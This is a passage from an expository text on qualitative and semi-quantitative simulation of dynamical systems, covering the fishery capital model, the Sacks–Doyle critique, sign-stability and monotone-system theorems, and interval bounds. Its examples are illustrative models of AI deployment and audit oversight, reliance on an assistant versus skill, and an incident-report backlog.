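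A modeller might know these orderings without knowing any of the four slopes, although partial numbers can also help. The orderings guarantee stability only near the resting point. The slopes may differ elsewhere, so a large shock could still lead to saturation or withdrawal. Small swings that grow may also stop growing once they are large and then repeat forever.

### The order of turning points survives

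The second derivatives are now

$$D'' = g'(D)\,D' - p'(R)\,R', \qquad R'' = q'(D)\,D' - s'(R)\,R'$$

At a turning point in deployment, *D*′ is zero, so the new term vanishes and the first equation reduces to its original form. The second equation is unchanged. The turning points therefore come in the same order as in the original model, whether the swings are damped or growing. If the system runs away, any turning points along the way also follow this order.

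The earlier prediction that the number of audit teams is the same at every peak and trough in deployment holds when demand is constant, but it fails here. Restraint now has to match demand that rises with deployment, so higher peaks come with more teams. In the growing version, there are about 22 teams at the first peak and 30 at the third. Counting teams at successive peaks would therefore be one way to check whether deployment increases demand for more deployment, provided nothing else is changing demand.

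### Why the output grows so fast

A qualitative simulation can also branch thousands of times over differences nobody cares about. These branches are often real behaviours, so removing the spurious ones doesn't solve the problem.

One cause is chatter, which in the first phase of the original model affects only the growth rate of oversight. When demand is self-reinforcing, chatter also affects the growth rate of deployment, because demand and restraint both increase and the signs don't determine which increases faster.

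Clancy and Kuipers developed two ways of merging chattering states. One runs a smaller simulation inside the chattering region to find which variables are free. The other works this out from the constraints and the current state, which is much faster when many variables chatter. The two methods gave the same number of behaviours wherever both finished. The unmerged runs in this table stopped at a limit of 5,000 states.

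| Model | Variables | Chattering variables | Behaviours before merging | Behaviours after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three connected tanks | 16 | 1 | More than 1,845 | 1 |
| Glucose and insulin | 11 | 2 | More than 2,807 | 41 |
| Cooling plant | 15 | 10 | More than 4,095 | 1 |
| Heart | 42 | 28 | More than 2,784 | 200 |

The other cause is unrelated events whose order the model doesn't determine. Suppose the company sells its system in five cities that don't influence one another, and deployment peaks once in each. The peaks can occur in 541 different orders, counting ties. With ten cities there are more than 100 million.

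*Qualitative simulation as a temporally-extended constraint satisfaction problem* (Clancy and Kuipers, 1998) presents DecSIM, a program that keeps every real behaviour without listing these orders. The modeller divides the variables into components, and DecSIM simulates each component together with the outside variables that directly influence it. It then checks that each component's behaviour fits at least one combination of behaviours for the others.

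For eight water tanks that drain one into the next, DecSIM took 12 seconds and QSIM took 236. The speedup depends on how the components are connected. When the level in the last of seven tanks controlled the flow into the first, DecSIM took 116 seconds and QSIM took about four hours. With eight tanks in this loop, QSIM could not finish and DecSIM's time nearly quadrupled to 442 seconds. A loop of three or more components can also make DecSIM list combinations that QSIM would have excluded, though Clancy and Kuipers hadn't seen this in any model they tested. A model in which deployment affects incidents, incidents affect public trust, and trust affects deployment would have such a loop if each were its own component.

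The review *Qualitative Simulation and Related Approaches for the Analysis of Dynamical Systems* lists spurious behaviours and the explosion of predictions among the problems that had "seriously compromised" realistic applications. Kuipers was more optimistic in 2001 and wrote that merging and decomposition had "in principle" eliminated intractable branching. Even if he was right, these methods remove only distinctions that don't matter to the modeller. The simulation would still branch on whether deployment settles or runs away, because that distinction does matter.

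### A fishery as a test on a social system

*A Qualitative Dynamical Modelling Approach to Capital Accumulation in Unregulated Fisheries* (Eisenack, Welsch and Kropp) applies the method to a system in which people and their environment affect each other. In the model, identical firms compete for one stock of fish. They invest in boats and gear, which wear out over time and have little other use. Each firm ignores how its own catch affects future stocks.

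The model has three quantities that change according to rate equations: the fish stock, the firms' capital and their investment. Its main constraints are:

| Quantity | Constraint |
|---|---|
| New fish | Rise with the stock up to a maximum, then fall; zero with no fish and at the largest stock the sea can support |
| Fish stock | Changes by new fish minus the catch |
| Catch | Rises with the fish stock and with capital |
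| Capital | Changes by investment minus wear |
| Saving from extra capital | Rises with the catch; falls as the fish stock or capital grows |
| Investment | Its rate of change depends on the cost of owning capital and the saving it brings |

An important landmark is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that new fish can replace.

The simulation produced 467 qualitative states. Eisenack and colleagues grouped those with the same values for fish stock, catch and capital, which left 19 groups. They drew an arrow between two groups if any state in one could lead to a state in the other. The grouped graph may contain routes that no single sequence of states follows, but it keeps every original sequence, so a claim that holds on every route also holds for every original sequence. However, the program discarded some exact coincidences, such as a fish stock that stays steady at exactly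 the level that gives the maximum yield, so the coverage guarantee doesn't extend to those cases.

#### Fleets grow after catches fall

The main result is that every fishery in the model that starts with a lightly fished stock goes through at least one period in which the catch is falling while capital is still growing, unless the stock collapses first. Eisenack and colleagues proved this by following all the routes from that starting point.

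The same conclusion follows from a short calculation. Write *h*(*x*, *k*) for the catch, where *x* is the fish stock and *k* is capital, and *h*ₓ and *h*ₖ for the amounts by which it rises with each. Then

$$h' = h_x\,x' + h_k\,k'$$

When the catch peaks, *h*′ is zero. If the fish stock is falling then, the first term is negative, so the second must be positive and capital must be growing. Because capital changes smoothly, it keeps growing for some time after the catch starts to fall. During a boom, firms can catch more from a shrinking stock only by adding boats, so no one can tell from the size of the fleet that the catch is about to peak.

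#### Comparison with whales and cod

Eisenack and colleagues compared the qualitative model with blue whale hunting between 1946 and 1980. At first the whale stock fell while capital grew. Capital then fell quickly while the stock continued to fall, and finally the stock recovered slowly. This sequence is among the model's possible outcomes. Some earlier models had the fleet jump in size at the start and end because they assumed linear investment costs.

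They also used the graph to compare two cod fisheries in crisis. Canada banned foreign trawlers from the Grand Banks in 1977 but subsidised its own fleet, whose capital kept growing. The stock may have recovered slightly, but it never reached a safe level. Heavy fishing resumed and the stock collapsed. It had not recovered when the study was published. In the Barents Sea, Norway introduced tradable quotas, paid to remove ships and closed spawning grounds to fishing. Eisenack and colleagues place the Norwegian fishery in a group with a better starting point for sustainable management, though they warn that looser limits could restart the cycle.

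These comparisons are weak evidence for the model. The graph has many routes, and the researchers chose the routes that matched the history after the events. They raise this concern and answer that the model excludes some patterns, such as a boom in which the fleet shrinks before the catch does. The cod fisheries were also regulated, so the model of an unregulated fishery describes them only before and after the interventions.

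#### Recovery or extinction

In the model, once capital starts to fall, an overfished stock may die out, or it may recover and go through another boom and bust. The signs in the model don't determine which happens, or whether repeated cycles settle down. According to Eisenack and colleagues, the outcome depends on how fast fish reproduce, how fast boats wear out, and what investment and fishing cost. They add that you cannot in general read probabilities off the graph, because the chance of each next state also depends on earlier states.

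Proving that recovery and extinction are both possible would take a witness for each, which the graph alone doesn't provide. But the graph shows a manager where to intervene. Some moves between groups are irreversible while the fishery stays unregulated, and the first occurs when the catch passes the maximum sustainable yield. Once the stock and the catch are both falling, Eisenack and colleagues consider limits on fishing capacity and effort more important than limits on the catch.

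### The charge that it handles only simple systems

Sacks and Doyle made the best-known attack on the method in *Prolegomena to Any Future Qualitative Physics* (1992), more than a decade before the fishery study. They argued that after fifteen years of research the method could successfully analyse only "a handful of simple systems". They found 37 worked examples in the 55 papers of a standard collection from 1990. Many looked complicated only because they used several monotonic functions where one would do. For example, the sum of two increasing functions is also increasing, so one M+ can replace both. After such simplifications, 30 of the 37 examples reduced to three forms.

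| Form | Typical system | Examples | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*′ = M−(*x*) | Liquid levelling out in a U-shaped tube | 16 | Full |
| *x*″ = M−(*x*′) + M−(*x*) | A weight on a spring with friction | 11 | Partial |
| Two linked equations of the form *x*′ = M−(*x*) | Connected tanks | 3 | Full |
| No change over time | An electrical bridge circuit | 5 | Full |
| Other | A transistor | 2 | Partial |

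Mathematicians had fully analysed all of these long before. If restraint is linear, the original deployment–oversight model has the same form as the spring with friction, so it is among the systems that Sacks and Doyle considered only partly solved. They pointed out that a graph of qualitative states shows damped, steady and growing swings as the same cycle. That difference is often what an engineer most needs to know. In their example of a child on a swing, damped motion makes the child unhappy, but growing motion puts the child in danger.

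Their most damaging argument rests on the fact that any reasonably well-behaved function is the difference between two increasing functions. Suppose oversight adjusted to deployment at once, so that restraint was simply an increasing function of *D*. With constant demand, *D*′ would fall as *D* rose, and deployment would move towards its resting point without swings. With self-reinforcing demand, which adds only one plus sign to the model, *D*′ would be one increasing function minus another. It could then be almost any function of *D*, so the model would barely constrain the outcome.

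Sacks and Doyle concluded that researchers should automate the methods experts already use. An expert starts with a specific equation, often a linear one, compares its solutions with observations and revises it. Computer experiments then show which long-run behaviours occur for which parameter values.

#### The replies

The journal *Computational Intelligence* printed the article with a set of responses. Daniel Weld's introduction, as listed on SciSpace, describes "a dizzying array of positions", many of them favourable to the field. B. Chandrasekaran replied that research should draw even more on how people reason about the physical world, and use formal analysis for clearly defined subproblems. *Narrow views, old talks, new beginnings* (Williams, Shirley and colleagues, 1992) aims to clarify the field's goals. *On shooting flies with cannon balls and elephants with rubber bands* (Joskowicz,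 1992) was another reply.

*The Physics of Futures Past* (Forbus, 1991) rebuts Sacks and Doyle in detail. Forbus argued that prediction had never been the field's only goal, since researchers also worked on diagnosis, explanation, teaching and design. He thought counting equations was a poor measure of progress, particularly because Sacks and Doyle had left out examples published without equations, such as a steam plant. Counting also ignores how a program arrives at its equations. Before two connected containers can be treated as a U-shaped tube, someone must establish that the pipe is open and that both containers always hold liquid, and Forbus's programs did this automatically.

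Forbus also defended ambiguity. He compared the graph of states to a grammar, which isn't a failure just because we can't use it to predict the next word of a sentence. A branch shows where more knowledge is needed. During early design, it can also reveal a dangerous state while designers can still choose parameters that rule that state out.

In an afterword, Sacks and Doyle agreed that every useful abstraction hides some distinctions, but objected that this one hides distinctions that matter. They seem right about self-reinforcing deployment, where the signs don't determine whether a disturbance dies out or ends in withdrawal. Forbus's point also holds there, though, because the branch led directly to two orderings that someone could investigate.

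The fishery study gives each side some support. Sacks and Doyle had complained that the literature contained no case in which the method did better than experts with specific equations. Eisenack and colleagues established an order of events for every parameter value, in a field where economists had often simplified their models to keep them solvable. But the short calculation above gives the same result with ordinary calculus and no simulation. The simulation adds a description of everything else that could follow.

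Sacks and Doyle saw no reason to impose guarantees on everyday engineering, but called them appropriate to a narrower range of "exotic, great-stakes applications". Some AI deployments plausibly belong in that range. The experts' alternative, revising a specific equation against observations, is also harder to apply to these deployments because the most important observations come only after deployment.

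## Reading bounds directly from the signs of the loops

A short calculation reproduced the main fisheries result without simulation. Some bounds take even less work, because several theorems rule out certain kinds of long-run behaviour using only the signs of the feedback loops. A modeller applies them by listing the loops and counting the minus signs.

The input is the model's sign pattern, a table that records whether each variable raises, lowers or doesn't affect the rate of change of every variable, including its own. For the deployment–oversight model with constant demand, the table looks like this:

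| | Effect of *D* | Effect of *R* |
|---|---|---|
| **On the growth of *D*** | 0 | − |
| **On the growth of *R*** | + | − |

In *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology*, Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025) survey what such tables imply. They call a property structural if every system with the given structure has it, whatever its parameter values, and robust if it holds for all parameter values within stated ranges. The fixed order of turning points in deployment and oversight is structural.

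### A model of reliance and skill

Suppose a profession adopts an AI assistant. Let *X* measure how much its members rely on the assistant and *Y* how well they work without it. People with little skill rely on the assistant more, and people who rely on it more get less practice, so each quantity lowers the other. (This is a premise of the model. Whether AI use really lowers skill is an empirical question.) One way to write it is

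$$X' = \frac{a}{1+Y^n} - X, \qquad Y' = \frac{a}{1+X^n} - Y$$

Reliance builds up at a rate of at most *a*, and more slowly when skill is high. Skill builds up at the same maximum rate, and high reliance slows it. Both fade if nothing renews them. The exponent *n* sets how abruptly one quantity suppresses the other. Suppression is gradual when *n* = 1, but when *n* = 4 it stays weak until the suppressing quantity gets close to 1, then strengthens quickly.

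The idea of mutual suppression comes from biology. *The Planar Case of Thomas' Positive Circuits Conjecture* (Natan Katz, 2025) traces it to Delbrück, who suggested in the late 1940s that it could explain how cells become different types.

The loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing: more reliance means less skill, which means still more reliance.

### Several end states require a reinforcing loop

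In 1981 the biologist René Thomas conjectured that a system can have several resting points only if it contains a reinforcing loop. Soulé (2003) proved this for differential equations in general in *Graphic requirements for multistationarity*. The theorem requires that the rates of change be differentiable functions of the variables, that the variables range over an open region (one that doesn't include its edges), and that at least two of the resting points be nondegenerate, meaning that the determinant isn't zero there. Under these conditions, the signs of the effects contain a reinforcing loop somewhere in the region. A variable that directly speeds up its own growth counts as a loop of one.

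The reason is easiest to see with two variables. If neither speeds up its own growth, their effects on themselves are −*s*₁ and −*s*₂, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are zero or positive. If their effects on each other are *b* and *c*, the determinant is *s*₁*s*₂ − *bc*. Without a reinforcing loop, *bc* is zero or negative, so *s*₁*s*₂ and −*bc* are never negative and cannot cancel. Soulé extended this to any number of variables with a theorem that Gale and Nikaido had proved for mathematical economics. It implies that the rates of change can all be zero at no more than one nondegenerate point.

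The condition about edges matters for deployment. In the linear version with 0.04*D* new teams a month, the only resting point is 10 agencies and 4 teams. But if the company permanently shuts the product down once every agency has left, a system that starts with 5 agencies and 20 teams loses its last agency within a month and stays at zero. The model then has two end states without a reinforcing loop, which is possible because one of them lies at the edge of the range. Soulé gives a smooth counterexample of the same kind. He also shows that the rule holds with edges included if every quantity decays on its own and the modeller leaves this decay out of the loop diagram. Reliance and skill both decay on their own, but deployment doesn't.

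A reinforcing loop is necessary for several resting points but not sufficient, as two versions of the reliance–skill model with *a* = 2 show.

| | *n* = 1 | *n* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each quantity on the other at (1, 1) | −0.5 | −2 |
| Determinant at (1, 1) | 0.75 | −3 |
| Is (1, 1) stable? | Yes | No |
| Other resting points (*X*, *Y*) | None | (2.00, 0.12) and (0.12, 2.00), both stable |

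By the trace and determinant test, (1, 1) is stable when *n* = 1 and unstable when *n* = 4. When *n* = 4, the profession ends up with either high reliance and almost no unaided skill, or almost no reliance and high unaided skill. The high-reliance state is a lock-in because reliance rises again after a small reduction. Both versions have the same sign pattern, so the signs alone can't establish or rule out lock-in.

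Raising *a* doesn't produce lock-in if *n* = 1. At a resting point, *X*(1 + *Y*) and *Y*(1 + *X*) both equal *a*, so *X* = *Y*, and only one positive value of *X* satisfies *X*(1 + *X*) = *a*. Lock-in depends on how abruptly the suppression sets in, which *n* controls. With *a* = 2, the point (1, 1) becomes unstable when *n* rises above 2. *Detection of biological switches using the method of Gröebner bases* cites a proposal that biological switches need both positive feedback and this kind of abrupt response.

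The theorem also rules out little in a model with many loops, since at least one of them is likely to be reinforcing. *Graphical Requirements for Multistationarity in Reaction Networks and their Verification in BioModels* (2018) points out that a chemical network meets the condition whenever two molecules combine or one reaction is reversible. Large diagrams of AI and society probably have the same problem.

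### Sustained oscillation requires a balancing loop

Thomas made a matching conjecture about oscillation, which Angeli, Hirsch and Sontag (2007) proved in *Attractors in coherent systems of differential equations*. If every effect in a loop keeps the same sign everywhere, every loop between variables is reinforcing, and the region is open, then no repeating cycle can attract the courses that start near it. The theorem also rules out chaotic attractors in which a single course comes arbitrarily close to every point of the attractor. A variable's effect on itself doesn't count as a loop here, so the fading of reliance and skill doesn't affect whether the theorem applies.

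For reliance and skill, the reasoning about turning points from the hand simulation gives a stronger result. Write *f* for the function that suppresses reliance. At any moment when *X*′ is zero,

$$X'' = f'(Y)\,Y'$$

and the slope *f*′ is negative. Suppose reliance is rising while skill falls. If *X*′ fell to zero, *X*″ would be positive at that moment, which is impossible for a rate that has just fallen to zero. Reliance therefore keeps rising, and by the same argument skill keeps falling. If they start out moving in the same direction, one of them may turn, and after that they move in opposite directions for good. There can be only one reversal in total. Neither quantity can grow without limit, so both settle.

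This holds for every *a* and *n*, so if surveys showed reliance and skill rising and falling in repeated cycles, no choice of parameters could make the model fit. The cycles would have to come from something the model omits, such as a delay, a balancing loop or an outside rhythm like the school year. The theorem also would not apply if light use of the assistant built skill and heavy use eroded it, because the effect of use on skill would then change sign.

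### Stability whatever the strengths

A balancing loop permits sustained oscillation but doesn't guarantee it. In the original deployment–oversight model, every swing dies out. Economists in the 1960s looked for sign patterns that guarantee this near a resting point for every set of magnitudes, a property called sign stability. Quirk and Ruppert proposed five conditions in 1965:

1. No variable speeds up its own growth.
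2. No two variables both raise each other or both lower each other.
3. No loop passes through three or more variables.
4. At least one variable slows its own growth.
5. The determinant isn't zero.

*Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) reports that Jeffries and colleagues later showed the five conditions aren't quite sufficient, and that Yamada proved the exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the parameter space. If every variable slows its own growth, conditions 2 and 3 are sufficient without exceptions. *Local sign stability and its implications for spectra of sparse random graphs* (2023) credits this result to Maybee and Quirk.

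The deployment–oversight model with constant demand meets all five conditions, and because it has only two variables, the trace and determinant test confirms that there are no exceptions. Self-reinforcing demand violates condition 1. The reliance–skill model violates condition 2, so its stability depends on numerical values.

Condition 3 is the least intuitive because it excludes long balancing loops too. *Sign Stability via Root Locus Analysis* (2015) shows that any loop of three or more variables becomes unstable if its effects are strong enough. For example, a balancing loop of three variables that all fade at a rate of 1 becomes unstable when the product of its three effects exceeds 8. With four variables the limit is 4, and with two the loop stays stable however strong the effects are.

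So the stability of the original model depends on leaving out the time it takes to set up an audit team. Let *B* be the number of teams in preparation, and let them become operational at a rate *u*:

$$D' = 2 - 0.5R, \qquad B' = 0.04D - uB, \qquad R' = uB - 0.1R$$

The resting point is still 10 agencies and 4 teams, but it is stable only if *u* is above 0.1. If preparation takes more than ten months on average, small swings grow. Near that limit, each swing lasts about five years. The extra variable does not change the signs, since more deployment still leads to more oversight, and more oversight to less deployment. A modeller would conclude that the loop always settles if they drew it with two arrows, but not if they drew it with three.

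The signs do limit how a resting point can lose stability. Proverbio and colleagues describe a classification for systems in which every effect has a fixed sign. If all the loops between variables are balancing, a resting point can become unstable only through oscillation, and if they are all reinforcing, only in the way that leads to additional resting points. The delayed audit model follows the first pattern when *u* drops below 0.1, and reliance and skill follow the second when *n* passes 2.

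### Systems that preserve order

The reliance–skill model is a monotone system, a well-studied class. Sontag (2018), in *Monotone and near-monotone network structure (part I)*, gives a test for this class. A system is monotone if each variable can be labelled "up" or "down" so that every plus arrow joins variables with the same label and every minus arrow joins variables with different labels. Such a labelling exists exactly when every loop has an even number of minus signs, including loops that run against the direction of some arrows. The reliance–skill model passes with reliance labelled "up" and skill labelled "down". The deployment–oversight model fails because its loop has one minus sign.

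A monotone system preserves order. If two hospitals follow the same equations and one starts with more reliance and less skill than the other, it will have more reliance and less skill at every later time.

Morris Hirsch developed the theory of these systems and showed that almost every starting point leads towards the set of resting points. This result requires the system to be strongly monotone, so that a difference in one variable spreads to all the others, and its variables to stay bounded. *On a Class of Decentralized Feedback Controllers for the Networked Bivirus* (Gracy, Ye and Anderson, 2026) adds that if there are finitely many resting points, the system typically converges to a stable one. The exceptions include starting with reliance and skill exactly balanced when *n* = 4, which leads to the unstable point (1, 1).

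Gracy and colleagues also show that we can infer little from the signs about where a system settles. They modelled two viruses that compete for the same hosts, with a recovery rate of 1 for both and infection rates of 3 and 2. The stronger virus drove out the weaker one. They then made recovery from the stronger virus speed up as that virus spread, which left the signs unchanged. When this response, meant to reduce infection, was strong enough, the system still settled, but the weaker virus survived alongside the stronger one.

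In *Multi-Stability in Monotone Input/Output Systems*, Angeli and Sontag find the end states by cutting the loop at one point. In the reliance–skill model, this means holding skill at a level *u*, letting reliance settle, and finding the level *k*(*u*) at which skill would settle given that much reliance. The resting points are the levels at which *k*(*u*) = *u*, and almost every start leads to one where the slope of *k* is below 1. At *u* = 1 the slope is 0.25 for *n* = 1 and 4 for *n* = 4. The test requires the curve of *k* but not the speed of any response. For an AI assistant, that would mean measuring how far skill eventually falls at each level of reliance, which is still demanding but less so than fitting a full simulation.

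*Online Feedback Optimization for Monotone Systems without Timescale Separation* (Bianchi and Dörfler, 2025) uses a related theorem for balancing loops to guarantee convergence however fast or slow each part responds. The theorem requires that cutting the loop leave a monotone system that settles for every constant input. If repeatedly feeding the settled output back in as the next input always converges to the same value, so does every bounded course of the complete loop. The test is cautious. For the balancing loop of three quantities that fade at a rate of 1, it guarantees convergence only if the product of the effects is below 1, although small swings die out whenever the product is below 8.

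### The direction of a long-run response

People deciding about deployment often want to know what a permanent change would do, such as extra funding for audits. Ecologists answer such questions with loop analysis, which Richard Levins introduced in the 1970s. It starts from a stable resting point and a small, steady push on one variable *j*, and gives the eventual change in another variable *i*:

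$$\frac{\text{change in } i}{\text{push on } j} = \frac{\sum_{\text{paths from } j \text{ to } i} (\text{effects along the path}) \times (\text{determinant of the variables off the path})}{\text{determinant of the whole system}}$$

The effects along a path are multiplied together. Each determinant is calculated from the table of effects with every sign reversed, and it equals 1 if no variables are left. Stability makes the denominator positive, so the signs of the terms in the numerator determine the direction of the change.

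For deployment and oversight with constant demand, every direction follows from the signs.

| Permanent change | Deployment | Oversight | In the linear version with 0.04*D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| More demand | Rises | Rises | Demand of 2.5 instead of 2 a month: 12.5 agencies, 5 teams |
| More new audit teams | Falls | Unchanged | An extra 0.1 teams a month: 7.5 agencies, 4 teams |

Surprisingly, the second row shows that extra funding for audits raises the number of teams only temporarily. As deployment falls and incidents become rarer, governments set up fewer teams of their own, until the total is back where it started. An evaluator who counted teams after a few years would wrongly conclude that the funding had no effect.

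If demand reinforces itself and the resting point is stable, extra funding eventually *lowers* the number of teams. Demand falls along with deployment, so fewer teams can hold it in check.

#### When paths oppose each other

Suppose a training programme raises unaided skill directly but also teaches people to use the assistant, which raises reliance. The direct path from training to skill is positive and the path through reliance is negative, so the signs alone don't determine whether the programme raises or lowers skill in the long run. In the version with *a* = 2 and *n* = 1, it raises skill only if its direct push on skill is more than half as large as its push on reliance.

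The extended system isn't monotone, because training would need the same label as both reliance and skill, whose labels differ. No arrow leads back to training, so the system still has no balancing loop, and the theorem of Angeli and colleagues still rules out attracting cycles. The signs therefore limit the kind of long-run behaviour this system can have, but they don't determine the direction of its response.

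Some combinations of loops can also make the direction of a response ambiguous. Yu and Sontag (2026), in *On non-monotonic steady state response curves*, studied stable systems in which no variable speeds up its own growth. They proved that a response can change direction as the push gets stronger only if the system has opposing paths or a particular combination of reinforcing and balancing loops. In that combination, the reinforcing loop shares no variable with at least one path from the push to the response. The loop can make the determinant of the variables off that path negative, which reverses the sign of the path's contribution.

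Proverbio and colleagues report that biological models often have surprisingly few undetermined responses. They compare two models of how a protein carries a fatty molecule called ceramide between membranes in a cell. In one model the protein shuttles back and forth, and in the other it attaches to both membranes and swings its neck. The swinging model implies a decrease in response to one permanent change, while the shuttle model leaves the direction undetermined. An experiment that found an increase would rule out the swinging model, whatever its parameter values.

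### What a "no" leaves open

A structural test gives only a yes or a no, and Proverbio and colleagues stress that a "no" doesn't show how often the property fails. The property might hold for almost all parameter values or for almost none. In the reliance–skill model, the absence of sustained oscillation is structural. Having a single stable state is not structural, but with *a* = 2 it is robust over any range of *n* that stays below 2.

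When the signs don't determine the direction of a response, Proverbio and colleagues propose drawing many sets of parameters and estimating the chance of each direction. A response that is positive in 98% of draws is practically positive, even though the signs don't guarantee it. Allesina and Pascual did something similar for food webs, according to *Stability of Ecological Systems*. They took a stable web, generated 100 others with the same signs and random strengths, and counted how many were stable. These percentages depend on the distribution the modeller draws from, and nobody has a well-founded distribution for the effects of a new AI system.

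### What simulation adds

These theorems are easy to apply. Checking the reliance–skill model takes a few lines, and Sontag notes that a fast algorithm can run the labelling test on large networks. But most of the theorems describe the long run, and they concern resting points and attractors inside the range of the variables. Starting from launch, the deployment–oversight model has three kinds of ending, two of which, saturation and complete withdrawal, lie at the edges of that range. Someone who used only the theorems would find a single resting point that is always stable and might never consider the other two endings. Qualitative simulation lists them because its landmarks include the edges.

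Simulation also gives the order of events from a particular start. Suppose the profession takes on trainees with reliance *X* = 0.2 and skill *Y* = 0.1. Both quantities rise at first. Qualitative simulation then predicts that reliance starts to fall, that skill starts to fall, or that the two settle together. With *a* = 2 and *n* = 1, reliance peaks and then declines while skill keeps rising towards 1. With *n* = 4, skill climbs to about 0.87 after 1.1 units of time, then falls to 0.12, while reliance rises to 2. A trial that ended after one unit of time would record rising skill in both cases.

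## Narrowing the envelope with partial numbers

The signs in the reliance–skill model don't determine whether a trainee's skill keeps rising or collapses, because that depends on numbers. People who run a system rarely know these numbers exactly, but they can often put limits on them. Semi-quantitative simulation adds these limits to a QDE and removes the behaviours that conflict with them.

The limits can be an interval that contains a landmark's unknown value, or two curves that an M+ or M- function always stays between. Kuipers describes a program called Q2 that combines both kinds of limit with QSIM's output.

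Suppose the audit teams in the deployment–oversight model share one queue of incident reports. Let *B* be the backlog, the number of reports waiting. New reports arrive at a rate *u* per week, and the teams clear them at a rate *c*(*B*), which rises with the backlog because managers move staff onto a long queue:

$$B' = u - c(B)$$

The queue also has a capacity, beyond which reports go unread. Starting from an empty queue with constant arrivals, QSIM lists three behaviours: the backlog settles below capacity, exactly at capacity, or overflows. Suppose the managers estimate that 4 to 8 reports arrive each week, that capacity is between 80 and 100, and that *c*(*B*) lies between 0.12*B* and 0.2*B*.

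### Refuting a behaviour with intervals

Q2 treats each behaviour as a set of equations that its landmarks must satisfy. It uses each equation to calculate an interval for one quantity from the intervals of the others, and keeps only the overlap with that quantity's existing interval. *Qualitative and quantitative simulation* (Berleant and Kuipers, 1997) gives an example in which *X* is between 2 and 5, *Y* is between 4 and 6, and their sum is between 0 and 7. The sum must be at least 6, so its interval shrinks to 6–7. Subtraction then narrows *X* to 2–3 and *Y* to 4–5.

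Q2 repeats this until the intervals stop shrinking or one becomes empty. An empty interval means that no equation within the limits can produce the behaviour, so Q2 deletes that behaviour.

For the backlog to overflow, it must still be rising when it reaches capacity. Its rate of change at that point is

$$u - c(\text{capacity}) \in [4, 8] - [0.12 \times 80,\; 0.2 \times 100] = [-16, -1.6]$$

When the backlog is at capacity, its rate of change is at most the fastest arrival rate minus the slowest clearing rate, which is negative. The backlog therefore can't overflow or settle exactly at capacity, which would require a rate of zero. In the remaining behaviour, the backlog settles where the teams clear reports as fast as they arrive, between 4/0.2 = 20 and 8/0.12 = 66.7 reports.

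Kuipers's example is a water tank with the same structure. The tank has a capacity between 80 and 100 units, water flows in at a rate between 4 and 8, and the outflow rises with the amount of water. Q2 rules out both overflow and settling exactly at the brim, and bounds the final amount of water between 5.15 and 56.7 units.

The result for the backlog depends heavily on the lower curve. If *c*(*B*) could be as low as 0.07*B*, the rate of change at capacity would lie between −16 and 2.4, and Q2 could not exclude overflow. With 8 new reports a week, clearing at 0.07*B* and a capacity of 80, the queue would in fact overflow after 17 weeks. Managers who had wrongly given 0.12*B* as the lower curve would have received a proof that overflow was impossible.

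They can check the critical assumption without estimating the whole curve. Overflow is impossible if the teams would clear more than 8 reports a week, a tenth of the queue, when 80 are waiting.

### Smaller time steps

Q2 gives little information about timing because it covers only the moments when some variable's qualitative value changes. In the backlog model, those are the start and the moment of settling. Q2 can show that settling takes at least 2.5 weeks, since the backlog has to reach 20 and cannot grow by more than 8 a week, but it can't give a useful range for week ten.

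Berleant and Kuipers wrote a successor, Q3, that inserts extra time points between the existing ones. They tested it on a rocket fired straight up at 3,000 to 3,300 metres per second. QSIM listed a return to Earth and two kinds of escape as possible outcomes, and Q2 could not exclude any of them.

Q3 then added a moment 1,000 seconds after launch. By then the rocket can have climbed at most 3,300 kilometres. Gravity slows it by about 4.27 metres per second every second at that height, and by more lower down, so it must have lost at least about 4,270 metres per second. That is more than its initial speed, so it cannot still be rising. An escaping rocket would still be rising, so Q3 deleted both outcomes in which the rocket escapes. With 25 added moments, Q3 also produced much narrower bounds on the rocket's height and speed during the return flight.

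Berleant and Kuipers proved that adding moments narrows the bounds in a predictable way. Let *w*₀ be the width of the uncertainty at the start and *h* the longest time step. At any fixed later time, the width *w* satisfies

$$w \le K_1 w_0 + K_2 h$$

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are constants. If the model and its starting values are exact, *w*₀ is zero and the bounds close in on the true solution as the steps shrink. Otherwise some width can remain however small the steps are. The theorem covers rates of change built from basic arithmetic and variables that stay within a finite range. It also requires a gap between the possible times of neighbouring events, so that there is somewhere to insert a new moment.

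### Bounding trajectories

Kay and Kuipers (1993), in *Numerical Behavior Envelopes for Qualitative Models*, took a different approach, which replaces the uncertain equation with exact equations for its lower and upper bounds. For the backlog, the lower bound *L* combines the slowest arrivals with the fastest clearing, and the upper bound *U* does the reverse:

$$L' = 4 - 0.2L, \qquad U' = 8 - 0.12U$$

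Starting from an empty queue, the solutions are

$$L = 20\,(1 - e^{-0.2t}), \qquad U = 66.7\,(1 - e^{-0.12t})$$

After ten weeks, the backlog is therefore between 17.3 and 46.6 reports. The last column of the table shows how the upper bound changes if we ignore the limit on capacity and clearing can be as slow as 0.07*B*.

| Weeks | Lower bound | Upper bound with 0.12*B* | Upper bound with 0.07*B* |
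|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| 10 | 17.3 | 46.6 | 57.5 |
| 20 | 19.6 | 60.6 | 86.1 |
| Long run | 20 | 66.7 | 114.3 |

These bounds rest on a comparison principle. To rise above *U*, the real backlog would first have to equal *U*. At that moment it would be growing at *u* − *c*(*U*), which is at most 8 − 0.12*U*, the growth rate of *U*. The backlog therefore cannot exceed the upper bound, and the same reasoning applies to the lower one. *SQsim* (Kay, 1998) extends the argument to any number of variables by considering the first one that might cross its bound.

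The bounds still hold if arrivals vary, for example if 4 reports arrive one week and 8 the next. Overflow is still impossible, although the backlog may never settle. Tightening the bounds would require more information, because each bound is itself the solution of an equation that fits the model.

Intervals, added time steps and bounding trajectories all preserve QSIM's coverage guarantee, since they remove only behaviours and values that contradict the model. The calculations also have to allow for rounding. Q3 widens each calculated interval slightly to do this, but Kay's program uses an ordinary numerical solver and ignores its small errors.

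### Why bounds widen in feedback loops

Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a quantity as if it were independent. If *x* is between 1 and 2, then *x* − *x* is zero, but subtracting the intervals gives the interval from −1 to 1.

In a feedback loop, this error can compound. Suppose someone ignored the comparison principle and combined the extremes, calculating the backlog's fastest growth as 8 − 0.12*L* and its slowest as 4 − 0.2*U*. A higher *U* would then push *L* down, and a lower *L* would push *U* up, so the calculation would turn a balancing loop into a reinforcing one. After ten weeks the bounds would be −39 and 87 instead of 17.3 and 46.6.

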